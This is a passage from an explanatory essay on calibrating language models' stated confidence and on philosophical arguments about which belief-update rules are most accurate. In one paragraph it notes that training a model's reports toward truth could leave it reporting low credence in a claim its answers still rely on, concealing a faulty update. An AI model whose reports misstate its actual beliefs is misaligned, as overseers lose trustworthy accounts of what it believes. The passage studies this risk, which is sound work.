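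The effect of ordinary fine-tuning is harder to predict. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, and a gentler method worsened it by 9.1. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 12 confidence scores, based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples, across six models and three tasks. After fine-tuning, the scores were worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The direction of these changes could not be predicted from the original model.

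These scores resemble the measurements researchers use to judge whether a report is faithful. The paper found that they also depend on things other than the quality of an answer, such as its similarity to the training data. In one example, a model gave a score of 0.39 to the correct claim that lightning can strike twice in the same place and 0.70 to the false claim that it never does. A rise in token probability after fine-tuning can therefore reflect familiar wording as well as a firmer belief.

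### Whether an old correction survives an update

An evaluator who finds that a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it states a credence of 0.9 can read its 0.9 as 0.7. If fine-tuning then reduces its accuracy on those answers to 50 per cent, the old correction still gives 0.7, which is now too high by 0.2.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how quickly a related kind of correction goes out of date. They used conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The set includes every answer whose probability meets a threshold, which the researchers choose using held-out questions so that the set should contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

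They fine-tuned models from three families on a series of tasks and kept checking the earlier ones. In the most pronounced case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started. For the same model on a mixed series of tasks, they compared the old threshold with several ways of updating it:

| Correction | Coverage lost (percentage points) |
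|---|---|
| Threshold from before the fine-tuning | 33.1 |
| New threshold fitted only to the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescaled probabilities, fitted task by task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold fitted to all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New threshold for each task, from 200 held-out examples | 1.8 |

Changes in accuracy explained only 18 per cent of the variation in lost coverage in a smaller model, while shifts in the distribution of probabilities explained 89 per cent. So checking that a fine-tuned model's accuracy hasn't changed is a poor test of whether its old correction still works. The paper also reports that after a small model was trained on an unrelated task, its coverage on a test of logical inference fell from 0.87 to 0.34 with hardly any change in accuracy. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's accuracy was only about 30 per cent before that training, roughly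 what guessing among three labels would give.

Shihab and colleagues tested the probabilities of answer labels. Stated confidence may drift at a different rate, but it isn't guaranteed to stay constant either, so correcting it also requires fresh examples after each update. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) points out another limit of rescaling, which adjusts the final probabilities but ignores the changes that post-training makes to the intermediate steps of the computation. The paper's method uses the pre-trained model as a reference for correcting the post-trained one, so it requires a saved copy of the pre-trained model.

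### Remedies that aim at the truth

Developers can also train the report itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score to a model that expresses confidence as a token. The model answers a question and is about to write a number from 0 to 100. The method reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i, and an answer key supplies y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss is the average squared error over all the numbers the model might have written:

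loss = sum over i of qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "90" and 0.4 to "50". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. If its answer is right, the loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.106. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

The method doesn't need to be given the correct confidence for each question. As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right. Perfect training would therefore also remove the spread over neighbouring numbers, which Martorell and Bianchi found more informative than a model's single most probable rating.

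After the models were fine-tuned on one set of multi-step reasoning questions, average expected calibration error (ECE) across five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.378 to 0.287 in a Qwen model and from 0.439 to 0.188 in a Ministral model. The gains were uneven, with Llama's ECE falling from 0.48 to 0.04 on questions like those it was trained on, while Qwen's stayed at 0.13 on school arithmetic.

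Confidence-aware reinforcement learning lets the model write an answer with a confidence c and then scores both, instead of adjusting the probabilities of all the numbers at once. One method, RLCR, gives a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 earns −0.01.

The model learns only from confidence values that it actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies from three models before such training and found that fewer than 5 per cent stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They show that the push towards a given value is

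probability of writing the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

A model might answer a set of questions correctly 30 per cent of the time but almost always state a credence of 0.9. If it states 0.3 once in a thousand replies, the push towards 0.3 is 0.001 × 0.36 = 0.00036. If it stated 0.3 in a fifth of its replies, the push would be 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.058, about 160 times as strong.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC on the training problems did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. The narrow starting range hinders learning but does not prevent it, since AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.72 in the original model to 0.82 after RLCR.

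Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of right answers and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is still 0.6. They then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61 per cent of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns its reasoning only from the right answers, but learns confidence from all of them.

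Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original reduced the final ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning. On general reasoning, CalibSFT alone cut the original model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so its reports were better calibrated but less useful for identifying errors. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that trained models' reports cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. It proposes reading confidence from an output that training can adjust directly, rather than from a number the model samples as text.

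**Distilling self-consistency.** A model's answers to a repeated question contain more information about its reliability than the confidence it usually states. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to express this information in a single reply, and registered the plan and success criteria before collecting data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to each question determined its target confidence, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. The plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most frequent answer was correct, so that it would not learn false answers.

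The experiment failed. On new questions, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Removing the questions that the model usually got wrong had also removed nearly all the low targets, so the best strategy in training was to say 95 per cent every time.

Cacioli then restored those questions in an exploratory run outside the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the new model's stated confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, a gap of nearly 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in both groups. Its reports separate right answers from wrong ones but are badly calibrated, whereas a constant report of 0.7 can be calibrated without separating them. Accuracy on trivia again fell by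 about 7.5 points, and the result needs replication.

These targets come from the model's own samples, but they are based on how many answers were right, not how many agreed. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its measured credence in that answer is near 1, but this training teaches it to report 5 per cent.

Miao and Ungar use steering to change the model's stated confidence while it is running, without retraining it. To find a direction in the activations that controls stated confidence, they ask for a rating on the same question under 11 different instructions, some encouraging caution and others certainty. They then subtract the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. Adding a multiple of this direction raises or lowers the number the model states. They use held-out questions to measure what multiple produces each level of confidence. For a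 new question, they take a target confidence from the accuracy probe and add the multiple that should produce it.

On a mathematics benchmark, this method reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe the target as the model's internal estimate, but they fitted the probe to actual accuracy, so the method steers the stated confidence toward actual accuracy. The steered report also contains no information beyond the probe's output, which a researcher could read directly.

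Directions taken from the base models still moved the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that this control still works after post-training. The exact amounts to add may not carry over, because instruction-tuned Llama stated 88 per cent on average without steering, a different baseline from the base model's.

### Remedies that aim at the model's own credence

Other methods train the model to state its measured credence, regardless of whether its answer is right. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a multiple-choice question and state its confidence. They then copy the reply, replace the stated confidence with the token probability of the answer, and train the model to prefer the edited copy to the original.

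After training, the average gap between stated confidence and token probability fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 in Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's improvement is doubtful because its stated confidence and token probability already lay mostly between 90 and 100 per cent, so the training may only have reinforced high numbers. Training also changed the models' answers. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 33 to 21 per cent, and Llama's on a science test rose from 47 to 64 per cent. The training targets described the models before training, so they may no longer have matched the trained models' credences.

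*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) had more success by fine-tuning models to match their hedges to their own uncertainty. It reports large gains in faithfulness on several models, with little change in the content of the answers and no loss of accuracy. It also warns that training for calibration can overwrite a model's original beliefs by teaching it which answers are right. Reinforcement learning can also target the model's own credence, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback*. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability*, even training a model only to decide when to answer and when to delegate brought its stated confidence closer to its uncertainty.

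The choice of target matters most after an update that went wrong. If fine-tuning has given a model a false belief and developers then train its reports towards the truth, the model may learn to report a credence of 0.1 in the claim while its answers and choices still rely on it. The report then conceals the update. Truth is still the better target for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true. But an evaluator can convert faithful reports into calibrated ones by comparing them with outcomes, as long as the correction is recent. The evaluator generally can't recover faithful reports from calibrated ones, because credences of 0.9 and 0.7 can both end up as a report of 0.7.

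## Which update rule is best if updates never misfire

Conditionalization is the usual standard for deciding whether an update has misfired. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defend it by proving that, under certain conditions, an agent that hasn't yet seen its evidence expects conditionalization to leave it with more accurate credences than any other rule. One condition is that the agent will carry out the rule it picks. But even an agent that never misfires can face evidence the theorem doesn't cover, and philosophers disagree about which rule it should then follow.

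### The theorem, cell by cell

Suppose the agent in the museum example hasn't yet looked at the car park, and will learn either that it is empty or that it isn't. With the same probabilities as before, there are four possible states:

| | Museum closed | Museum open |
|---|---|---|
| Car park empty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Car park not empty | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A rule tells the agent to have some credence x in "closed" if it learns that the car park is empty, and some credence y if it learns that it isn't. The rule's expected Brier score, calculated from the agent's credences before it looks, is

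[0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x²] + [0.1 × (1 − y)² + 0.4 × y²]

Each pair of brackets covers one row of the table, which is one cell of the evidence. Because x appears only in the first cell and y only in the second, we can find the best value for each separately. The first cell equals 0.5 × [0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x²], which is half the score that an agent with a credence of 0.8 would expect from stating x. Under a strictly proper rule, such an agent does best by stating 0.8, so x should be 0.8. By the same reasoning, y should be 0.2. Conditionalizing gives these same credences, and their expected score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for ignoring the car park.

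The general proof repeats this step for every piece of evidence the agent might receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states the step for a single piece of evidence E. Across the states where E is true, the old credences conditional on E have the best expected score. Summing over all the possible pieces of evidence then gives the theorem, but only with several assumptions.

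The possible evidence propositions must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in each state, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the agent learns E in exactly the states where E is true, which is why the first cell can contain only the two states with an empty car park. Schoenfield says that Greaves and Wallace state only the partition assumption explicitly, although their argument needs both.

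Second, a rule must prescribe the same credences in any two states where the agent learns the same thing. Without this restriction, the best rule would be to have credence 1 in every truth, which would set x to 1 when the museum is closed and to 0 when it is open. Third, the agent must end up with the credences that the rule prescribes. Fourth, the agent's old credences must be coherent and the scoring rule must be strictly proper. Greaves and Wallace also prove a weaker result that doesn't require strict propriety. It allows the agent to adopt any credences that the conditionalized ones recommend.

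The theorem concerns expected accuracy. To conclude from it that conditionalization is rational, we must also accept that the rational rule is the one with the best expected accuracy, which is a central commitment of the accuracy-first programme.

### Williamson's unmarked clock

In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock case, the evidence doesn't form a partition. When the hand points to n, the agent's evidence is "n, give or take one", so the evidence is "12, 1 or 2" when the hand is at 1 and "1, 2 or 3" when it is at 2.

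These propositions overlap. If the hand is at 2, the agent learns "1, 2 or 3", although "12, 1 or 2" is also true. So the agent can't calculate a rule's expected score by taking each evidence proposition in turn and adding up the scores, weighted by probability, in the states where it is true. If all twelve positions are equally likely, each proposition has a probability of 1/4, and the twelve probabilities add up to 3. The sum would count every position three times, twice with credences that the agent wouldn't have there.

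A better way to compare rules is to score the credences the agent would end up with at each position. The table does this for three rules, summing the Brier scores for the twelve propositions of the form "the hand is at n". The last column gives the agent's credence in the truth about whether the position is odd or even. Each rule's results are the same at every position.

| Rule | Credence in the true position | Total Brier score | Credence in the truth about odd or even |
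|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old credences | 1/12 | 0.92 | 1/2 |
| Conditionalize on the evidence E | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| Conditionalize on "my evidence is E" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Conditionalization makes the agent's credences about the hand's position more accurate, but it makes its credences about whether that position is odd or even less accurate. If the hand is at 1, the evidence leaves open three positions, two of which are even, so the agent's credence in "even" rises to 2/3 when the truth is "odd". The same happens everywhere on the dial, so the agent can work out before it looks that conditionalizing will mislead it on this question. Gallow raises the related objection that conditionalization would let externalists raise their credence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not the claim is true, and concludes that externalists should reject the rule.

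### Conditionalizing on what one has learned

The rule in the table's last row is best for the clock, and Schoenfield proves that it is best in general. Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing the agent learns. If we count learning nothing new as learning a trivial truth, then exactly one proposition is the strongest thing the agent learns. So the propositions L(E) always form a partition, even when the propositions E overlap.

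An agent that carries out its rule has the credences prescribed for E exactly when L(E) is true. Its expected score is therefore a sum over the cells L(E), and the proof for the car park works again with these cells in place of the old ones. In each cell, the best credences are the old ones conditional on L(E):

new(H) = old(H | L(E))

Schultheis and others call this rule metaconditionalization. In the car park example, it agrees with ordinary conditionalization, because the agent learns that the car park is empty if and only if it is empty, so E and L(E) are equivalent. The two rules can differ only if the agent thinks E might be true without its learning E, or that it might learn E when E is false.

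On the clock, the agent's evidence is "12, 1 or 2" only when the hand is at 1. Under metaconditionalization, an agent with that evidence must therefore be certain that the hand is at 1, even though its eyesight settles the reading only to within one step. More generally, an agent that follows the rule is always certain of what it has learned, because conditionalizing on a proposition gives it a credence of 1.

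Schoenfield generalizes the point. Suppose rational credences depend on some other feature of the agent's situation, such as its experiences. If we divide the possible states by that feature, the same proof shows that the best rule makes the agent certain of the feature. Anyone who thinks rational rules have the best expected accuracy must therefore accept that there is a class of propositions a rational agent is certain of if and only if they are true.

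One might object that the agent can't carry out such a rule. Aaron Bronfman, whose work Schoenfield discusses, suggests comparing only the rules that an agent can competently execute. Schoenfield replies that an agent may be wrong about its own abilities, and that limiting the comparison to rules it believes it can execute leads to absurd requirements. For example, a parent might wrongly believe that they can't help being certain that their child is the best player on the team. That parent would be rationally required to be certain of it, even with clear evidence that the child is mediocre. Whatever rule remains under such a restriction also won't much resemble conditionalization.

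Schoenfield also replies that Greaves and Wallace are interested in ideal information processing, and that metaconditionalization only operates on what the agent has learned. The agent takes E, forms the proposition L(E) and conditionalizes on L(E). An ideal agent must also be certain of everything its evidence entails, however hard that is to work out. But L(E) need not follow from E. "The hand is at 12, 1 or 2" doesn't entail "the hand is at 1", so an agent that becomes certain of the second has gained information that its evidence didn't contain. Whether this counts as processing depends on whether the agent may use the fact that it has learned E, as well as E itself. Externalists and internalists disagree about whether it may.

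### The externalist's dilemma

Besides the clock case, evidence externalists often appeal to a sceptical case, which *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina, 2023) discusses. You are about to open your eyes and may seem to see a hand. If you really see a hand, you learn that you have one, but if a demon is deceiving you, you learn only that you seem to see one. You would also seem to see a hand if it were real, so when you are deceived, your evidence doesn't tell you which case you are in.

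Suppose your old credences were 0.5 that you would not have the experience of a hand, 0.4 that you would have the experience and a real hand, and 0.1 that the demon would deceive you into having the experience without a hand. If the demon deceives you, conditionalization gives you a credence of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that you have a hand. Metaconditionalization gives you a credence of 0, because if you had a hand, you would have learned more than that you have the experience. A victim of perfect deception would therefore have to be certain of being deceived to follow metaconditionalization.

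The clock case is more controversial than the hand case, even among externalists. In the hand case, your evidence fails to settle something, and you can't tell from it that it fails. In the clock case, your evidence settles that the clock's hand is at 12, 1 or 2, but you can't tell from it that it settles this. An externalist could accept that the first kind of failure is possible and deny that the second is, but either is enough to make the two rules differ.

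In the dilemma Zendejas Medina describes, externalism fails in both cases. If a rational agent's evidence always forms a partition, the theorem supports conditionalization, which then makes the agent certain what its evidence is. If the evidence can overlap, the generalized theorem supports metaconditionalization, which has the same result. Giving up accuracy as the standard doesn't remove the problem. The other well-known defence of conditionalization is that an agent with a different rule will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Matthias Hild showed in 1998 that when evidence can overlap, this argument also favours metaconditionalization.

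An internalist might accept the first half of the dilemma and insist that all evidence forms a partition. Schoenfield tests this with the example of someone about to turn on a radio, who may learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without the listener learning it, so the internalist has to say that the evidence is something else, perhaps that the radio reports rain. But the radio could report rain while the listener hears only static. If the evidence is instead that the listener experiences hearing the report, that experience may include a slight pause or an accent that the listener doesn't notice. The internalist would have to hold that a rational agent is certain in advance that it will learn every fact about its experience that it could learn, and that it will learn nothing else directly. But small children seem to learn about the weather before they have any concept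 of an experience.

Another possible way around the problem is to change the agent's starting credences. Instead of updating yesterday's credences on today's evidence, the agent could go back to an ur-prior, a set of credences it would have with no empirical evidence, and conditionalize it on everything it has learned so far. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that this doesn't help. According to Das, any accuracy-based defence of ur-prior conditionalization must assume that it is rational, before any experience, to be certain that one's evidence will always be true and that one will always have perfect introspective access to it. Das also argues that this assumption is incompatible with "evidence externalism", the view that evidence can entail substantial facts about the external world. Even for those who reject that view, Das thinks the prospects of such a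 defence are bleak.

### The plan for E and the plan for learning E

Zendejas Medina accepts Schoenfield's mathematics but denies that it shows which credences the agent should adopt. The theorem identifies which plan is best before the evidence arrives. Deriving a rule of rationality from it requires a further principle about which plans an agent must carry out. Under one such principle, an agent that learns E must carry out its best plan for the case where E is true. Under another, it must carry out its best plan for the case where it learns E. These two conditions are the same in the car park example, so the choice of principle makes no difference there, but they differ in the clock example, and only the second principle leads to metaconditionalization.

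Poker gives a reason to prefer the first principle. Suppose a player's best plan is to raise if they hold the strongest hand at the table. They do hold it, but they can't see the other hands, and their opponents' behaviour suggests that someone has a stronger one. Nobody would call the player irrational for not raising, since they haven't learned that they hold the strongest hand. Similarly, an agent that learns "12, 1 or 2" hasn't learned that this is its evidence, so it isn't required to carry out its plan for having that evidence.

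A more direct argument also supports the first principle. Learning E rules out none of the states in which E is true, so it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences among plans for E. Someone who planned to wear a raincoat if it rained can't cite the rain as the reason for taking an umbrella instead. And an agent whose evidence entails E can act on its plan for E.

The last step is to show that the best plan for E is to conditionalize on E. The overlapping propositions can't be combined into one overall plan, so Zendejas Medina compares plans for one proposition at a time. When two overall plans differ only in what they prescribe if E is true, the states where E is false cancel out, leaving a comparison of expected accuracy across the states where E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia proves that conditionalizing on E has the highest expected accuracy in this comparison, and that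 step doesn't require a partition. The result holds whether or not the agent can tell that E is its evidence.

Zendejas Medina also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose an agent's credence in A conditional on E was 0.8, but after learning E its credence in A is 0.6. A bet costs 60p and pays £1 if A is true. Before learning E, the agent strictly preferred to take the bet if E was true, with an expected gain of 20p. After learning exactly E, it is indifferent to the bet, so it has abandoned its plan for that case.

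The agent chooses its plan for "12, 1 or 2" by averaging over all three positions, but it learns that proposition only when the hand is at 1. At 12 and at 2 it learns something else and carries out a different plan. The average therefore gives two thirds of its weight to positions where the agent will never use the plan, which is why its credence about odd and even goes wrong every time. An agent that knows how its eyesight works can predict this before it looks.

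Zendejas Medina answers that the two rules address different questions, one about the best response to the fact that E is true and the other about the best response to having learned E. If an update rule is meant to capture what the evidence supports, the first question is the right one. "It is raining" gives hardly any support to "I have evidence about the weather", although "my evidence is that it is raining" entails it. This is a good reason to think that conditionalization describes evidential support, but a weaker reason to think that it serves accuracy, because the agent still expects metaconditionalization to give it more accurate credences if it can follow that rule.

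### Adding up many learning situations

Meehan and Zhang argue in *Bayes Is Back* (2025) that we can judge an update rule by its total expected accuracy across different learning situations, as well as by its expected accuracy in one. They propose a condition called global evidential constancy and show that conditionalization has the highest total of all the rules that meet it, even when the situations include some where the agent can't tell what its evidence is.

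Adding up scores across situations can reverse a ranking. Suppose three faulty instruments can all give the evidence "12, 1 or 2", but the first gives it only when the hand is at 12, the second only at 1 and the third only at 2. The agent must respond to this evidence in the same way whichever instrument it has. If it always becomes certain of 1, its Brier scores are 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 4. If it always gives each position a credence of 1/3, it scores 2/3 each time, for a total of 2. When the three cases are weighted equally, no fixed response has a lower total.

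This result depends largely on the restriction to a fixed response. Metaconditionalization prescribes certainty of 12 with the first instrument, of 1 with the second and of 2 with the third, and scores 0 in total. If constancy requires the same response to the same evidence in every situation, it rules this out. Such a requirement has some appeal, since it seems odd for the support a proposition gives to depend on what else one might have learned. But the agent knows which instrument it is looking at, and accuracy alone gives it no obvious reason to ignore this.

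### Following a rule and adopting it

Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* challenges an assumption that both halves of the dilemma share, that an agent who plans to follow a rule will follow it. Schultheis calls this planning "adopting" the rule. Schoenfield's result shows that an agent expects to be more accurate if it follows metaconditionalization than any other rule. It doesn't show that the agent should adopt metaconditionalization, unless the agent is sure to identify its evidence correctly. Externalists deny that even an ideally rational agent can be sure of this, so the usual argument for the dilemma assumes something they reject. Robert Steel had already made the same point about Greaves and Wallace's theorem in 2018.

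Schultheis nevertheless thinks that externalists face a real dilemma, and gives a new argument for it using a new rule, *accurate metaconditionalization*. Under this rule, the agent conditionalizes on "my evidence is E, and I have identified it correctly". Let c be the agent's credence that it will identify its evidence correctly. When c is 1, the agent expects to follow any rule it adopts, so Schoenfield's result applies and conditionalization has the worse expected score wherever the two rules disagree. The expected scores of adopting the two rules don't jump as c falls slightly below 1, so for some range of values just below 1, the agent still expects to do better by adopting the new rule.

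The general proof doesn't establish how wide that range is, although Schultheis notes that in some models of the clock any c above 0.5 is high enough. The proof also compares only two rules, so it doesn't show that the new one is the best to adopt. But it does show that externalists can't restore conditionalization just by admitting that agents are fallible about their evidence, because a fallible agent can still expect conditionalization to be the less accurate choice.

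Every immodest account leaves out the chance of failing to do what the rule prescribes. On the clock, metaconditionalization gets a perfect score of 0 because an agent that follows it is certain that the hand is at 1 whenever it is. But an agent that tries to follow it may misread the hand as being at 2 and become certain of that.

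## Which update rule is best if updates can misfire

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield, 2018) distinguishes the best plan to conform to from the best plan to make, to allow for agents that may fail to carry out a rule. For example, a holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but anyone who plans a moon holiday will probably end up staying home, so camping is the better plan to make.

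### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

In Schoenfield's main case, a pilot, Aisha, wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials, gauges and maps support one answer to a degree of 0.99, but working out which takes complex calculations. She concludes that she has enough, and the readings do support this. She then realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude reach the right answer only half the time.

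Philosophers disagree about what Aisha should now believe. Those who favour a steadfast response say her credence should be 0.99, because the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Calibrationists say 0.5, because she has no good reason to trust her conclusion. Conditionalization gives 0.99, as the steadfast view does, even if she includes her altitude in the evidence. An agent that conformed to the steadfast rule would expect a Brier score of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that conformed to the calibrationist rule.

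The ranking changes if we ask which plan Aisha should make. If she plans to be steadfast, she will end up with a credence of 0.99 in whichever answer her calculation gives her, and half the time that answer will be false. Her expected score is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² ≈ 0.49

If she plans to calibrate, she scores 0.25 whatever the truth is. If she plans to have a compromise credence of 0.7 in her answer, her expected score is 0.29. More generally, if her calculations are right with probability r, her best plan is to have a credence of r in the answer they give. This holds under any strictly proper scoring rule, for the same reason that an agent with a credence of 0.8 gets the best expected score by stating 0.8.

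Schoenfield assumes that a hypoxic pilot can still carry out the plan to calibrate, which is plausible because settling on 0.5 takes no difficult calculation. If Aisha is in perfect health, calibrating makes her less accurate, but she can't tell whether she is healthy. Schoenfield objects to planning to be steadfast because another plan has better expected results, not because the steadfast rule is too demanding. Even when parents can't judge their child's musical talent fairly, their evidence still supports some view of it.

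Topey argues in *Best Laid Plans* that the same rule is best whether we assess rules by the results of following them or by the results of planning to follow them. Greaves and Wallace's theorem compares only the rules available to the agent. Topey counts a rule as available if the agent can reasonably be sure that it will conform to the rule once it commits to doing so. By that definition, the steadfast rule isn't available to Aisha, so it can't beat calibrating even if we assess rules by the results of following them. Topey thinks any fault in the theorem lies in how far Greaves and Wallace idealize their agents, whose only limitation is a lack of information.

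If we compare only rules that an agent is sure to follow, we may be left with none that let it update. Isaacs and Russell point out that on the unmarked clock, where the agent may misread the hand by one step, it can be sure of following a rule only if the rule prescribes the same credences for neighbouring positions. Since this holds all the way round the dial, the rule must prescribe the same credences for all twelve positions, so the agent could never update. Topey's definition of a rule avoids this problem because it allows for randomness. The agent could be sure of following the rule "adopt, at random, the credences planned for the hand's position or for one of its neighbours". But to find the best rule of this kind, we need to know how the agent's attempts go wrong, and we need the same information to find the best plan to make.

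### Responding to the wrong evidence

Gallow gives a general rule for agents that may respond to evidence they don't have. As Isaacs and Russell describe the version published in 2021, the rule governs learning dispositions. A learning disposition assigns a set of credences to each proposition that might be the agent's total evidence. It misfires if the agent adopts the credences assigned to a proposition other than their actual total evidence.

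To illustrate this, Gallow imagines an agent in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and the agent tries to press the button with that number. Each button sets the agent's credences, which appear on a display outside the room. The agent's hands shake, so it sometimes hits a neighbouring button, and it never finds out when it has. It can choose in advance which credences each button sets, but it has no control over how much its hands will shake.

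Suppose the agent responds as if its experience had taught it e. Gallow's rule says that its new credence in H should be

new(H) = sum over f of old(H | experience teaches f) × old(experience teaches f | the agent responds as if to e)

The sum covers every f that experience might have taught the agent. The second factor is the probability that experience actually taught f, given how the agent responded. If the agent is certain never to misfire, this factor is 1 when f is e and 0 otherwise, and the rule becomes metaconditionalization.

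Gallow applies the rule to a simplified clock with four equally likely positions. The agent responds to the correct position 80 per cent of the time and to each neighbouring position 10 per cent of the time. When it responds as if the hand is at 2, it should therefore have a credence of 0.8 that the hand is at 2, 0.1 for each of 1 and 3, and 0 for 4. Its Brier score, summed over the four positions, is 0.06 when it has responded to the right position and 1.46 when it hasn't, so the expected score is

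0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 1.46 = 0.34

An agent that plans to be certain of the position it sees scores 0 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails, so its expected score is 0.40. An agent that ignores the clock scores 0.75. Gallow proves that his rule has the best expected accuracy of the options he considers available, under any strictly proper score that adds up the accuracy of individual credences.

An agent that updates by this rule need not become certain of anything. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent looks at a cloth in dim light, knowing that it is blue, violet or green. If the agent responds as if the cloth is blue, its credences should be 0.7 for blue, 0.2 for violet and 0.1 for green. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases that takes the new credences in the three colours directly from experience. In Gallow's account, these credences follow from how often the agent mistakes one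 colour for another.

The rule also avoids a form of self-deception that, according to Gallow (following Bernhard Salow), conditionalization allows. Suppose your credence that you are popular is 1/3. A friend who knows the truth hides a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3 if you aren't. The friend then shows you an empty cup, either 1 or 3. If your evidence is only that this cup is empty, conditionalization raises your credence that you are popular to 1/2, whichever cup you saw. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Under Gallow's rule, it stays at 1/3, because you are equally likely to be popular whichever cup the friend reveals.

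The rule's implications for what the agent knows about its own update are more debatable. On the four-position clock, an agent that has responded as if to 2 should have a credence of only 0.66 that it responded this way, with 0.16 for each neighbouring response and 0.02 for the opposite one. Yet button 2 could make the agent certain that button 2 had been pressed, and this belief would always be true. Gallow excludes such a button because an update rule must respond to what the screen shows, not to which button the agent hit. His conclusion that the agent should be unsure how it has updated therefore depends on this restriction, since such a button would be better if accuracy were the only criterion.

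### Guessing the state

Isaacs and Russell begin with states of the world and make no assumptions about evidence. In their guess models, a rule assigns a set of credences to each state. An agent that plans to follow the rule guesses which state it is in and adopts the credences planned for that state. Before any of this happens, the agent has a probability for every combination of state and guess. The best credence in state s to plan for guess t is

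P(s | guess t) = P(s and guess t) / P(guess t)

The proof works like the one for the car park, with the cases sorted by guess instead of by evidence. Aisha's plan to calibrate has the same form. If her answer is right with probability r, then r is the probability of that answer given that she has reached it.

In one of Isaacs and Russell's cases, an agent is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to walk in is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. The agent always recognises the friend, but takes a stranger for the friend half the time. There are three possibilities:

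- The friend comes in and the agent guesses "friend", with a probability of 1/2.
- A stranger comes in and the agent guesses "friend", with a probability of 1/4.
- A stranger comes in and the agent guesses "stranger", with a probability of 1/4.

Of the 3/4 probability that the agent guesses "friend", 1/2 belongs to cases where it is right. The best plan for that guess is therefore a credence of 2/3 that the person is the friend. The agent guesses "stranger" only when the person is a stranger, so the best plan for that guess is a credence of 0. The expected Brier score for this plan is

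1/2 × (1/3)² + 1/4 × (2/3)² + 1/4 × 0² ≈ 0.167

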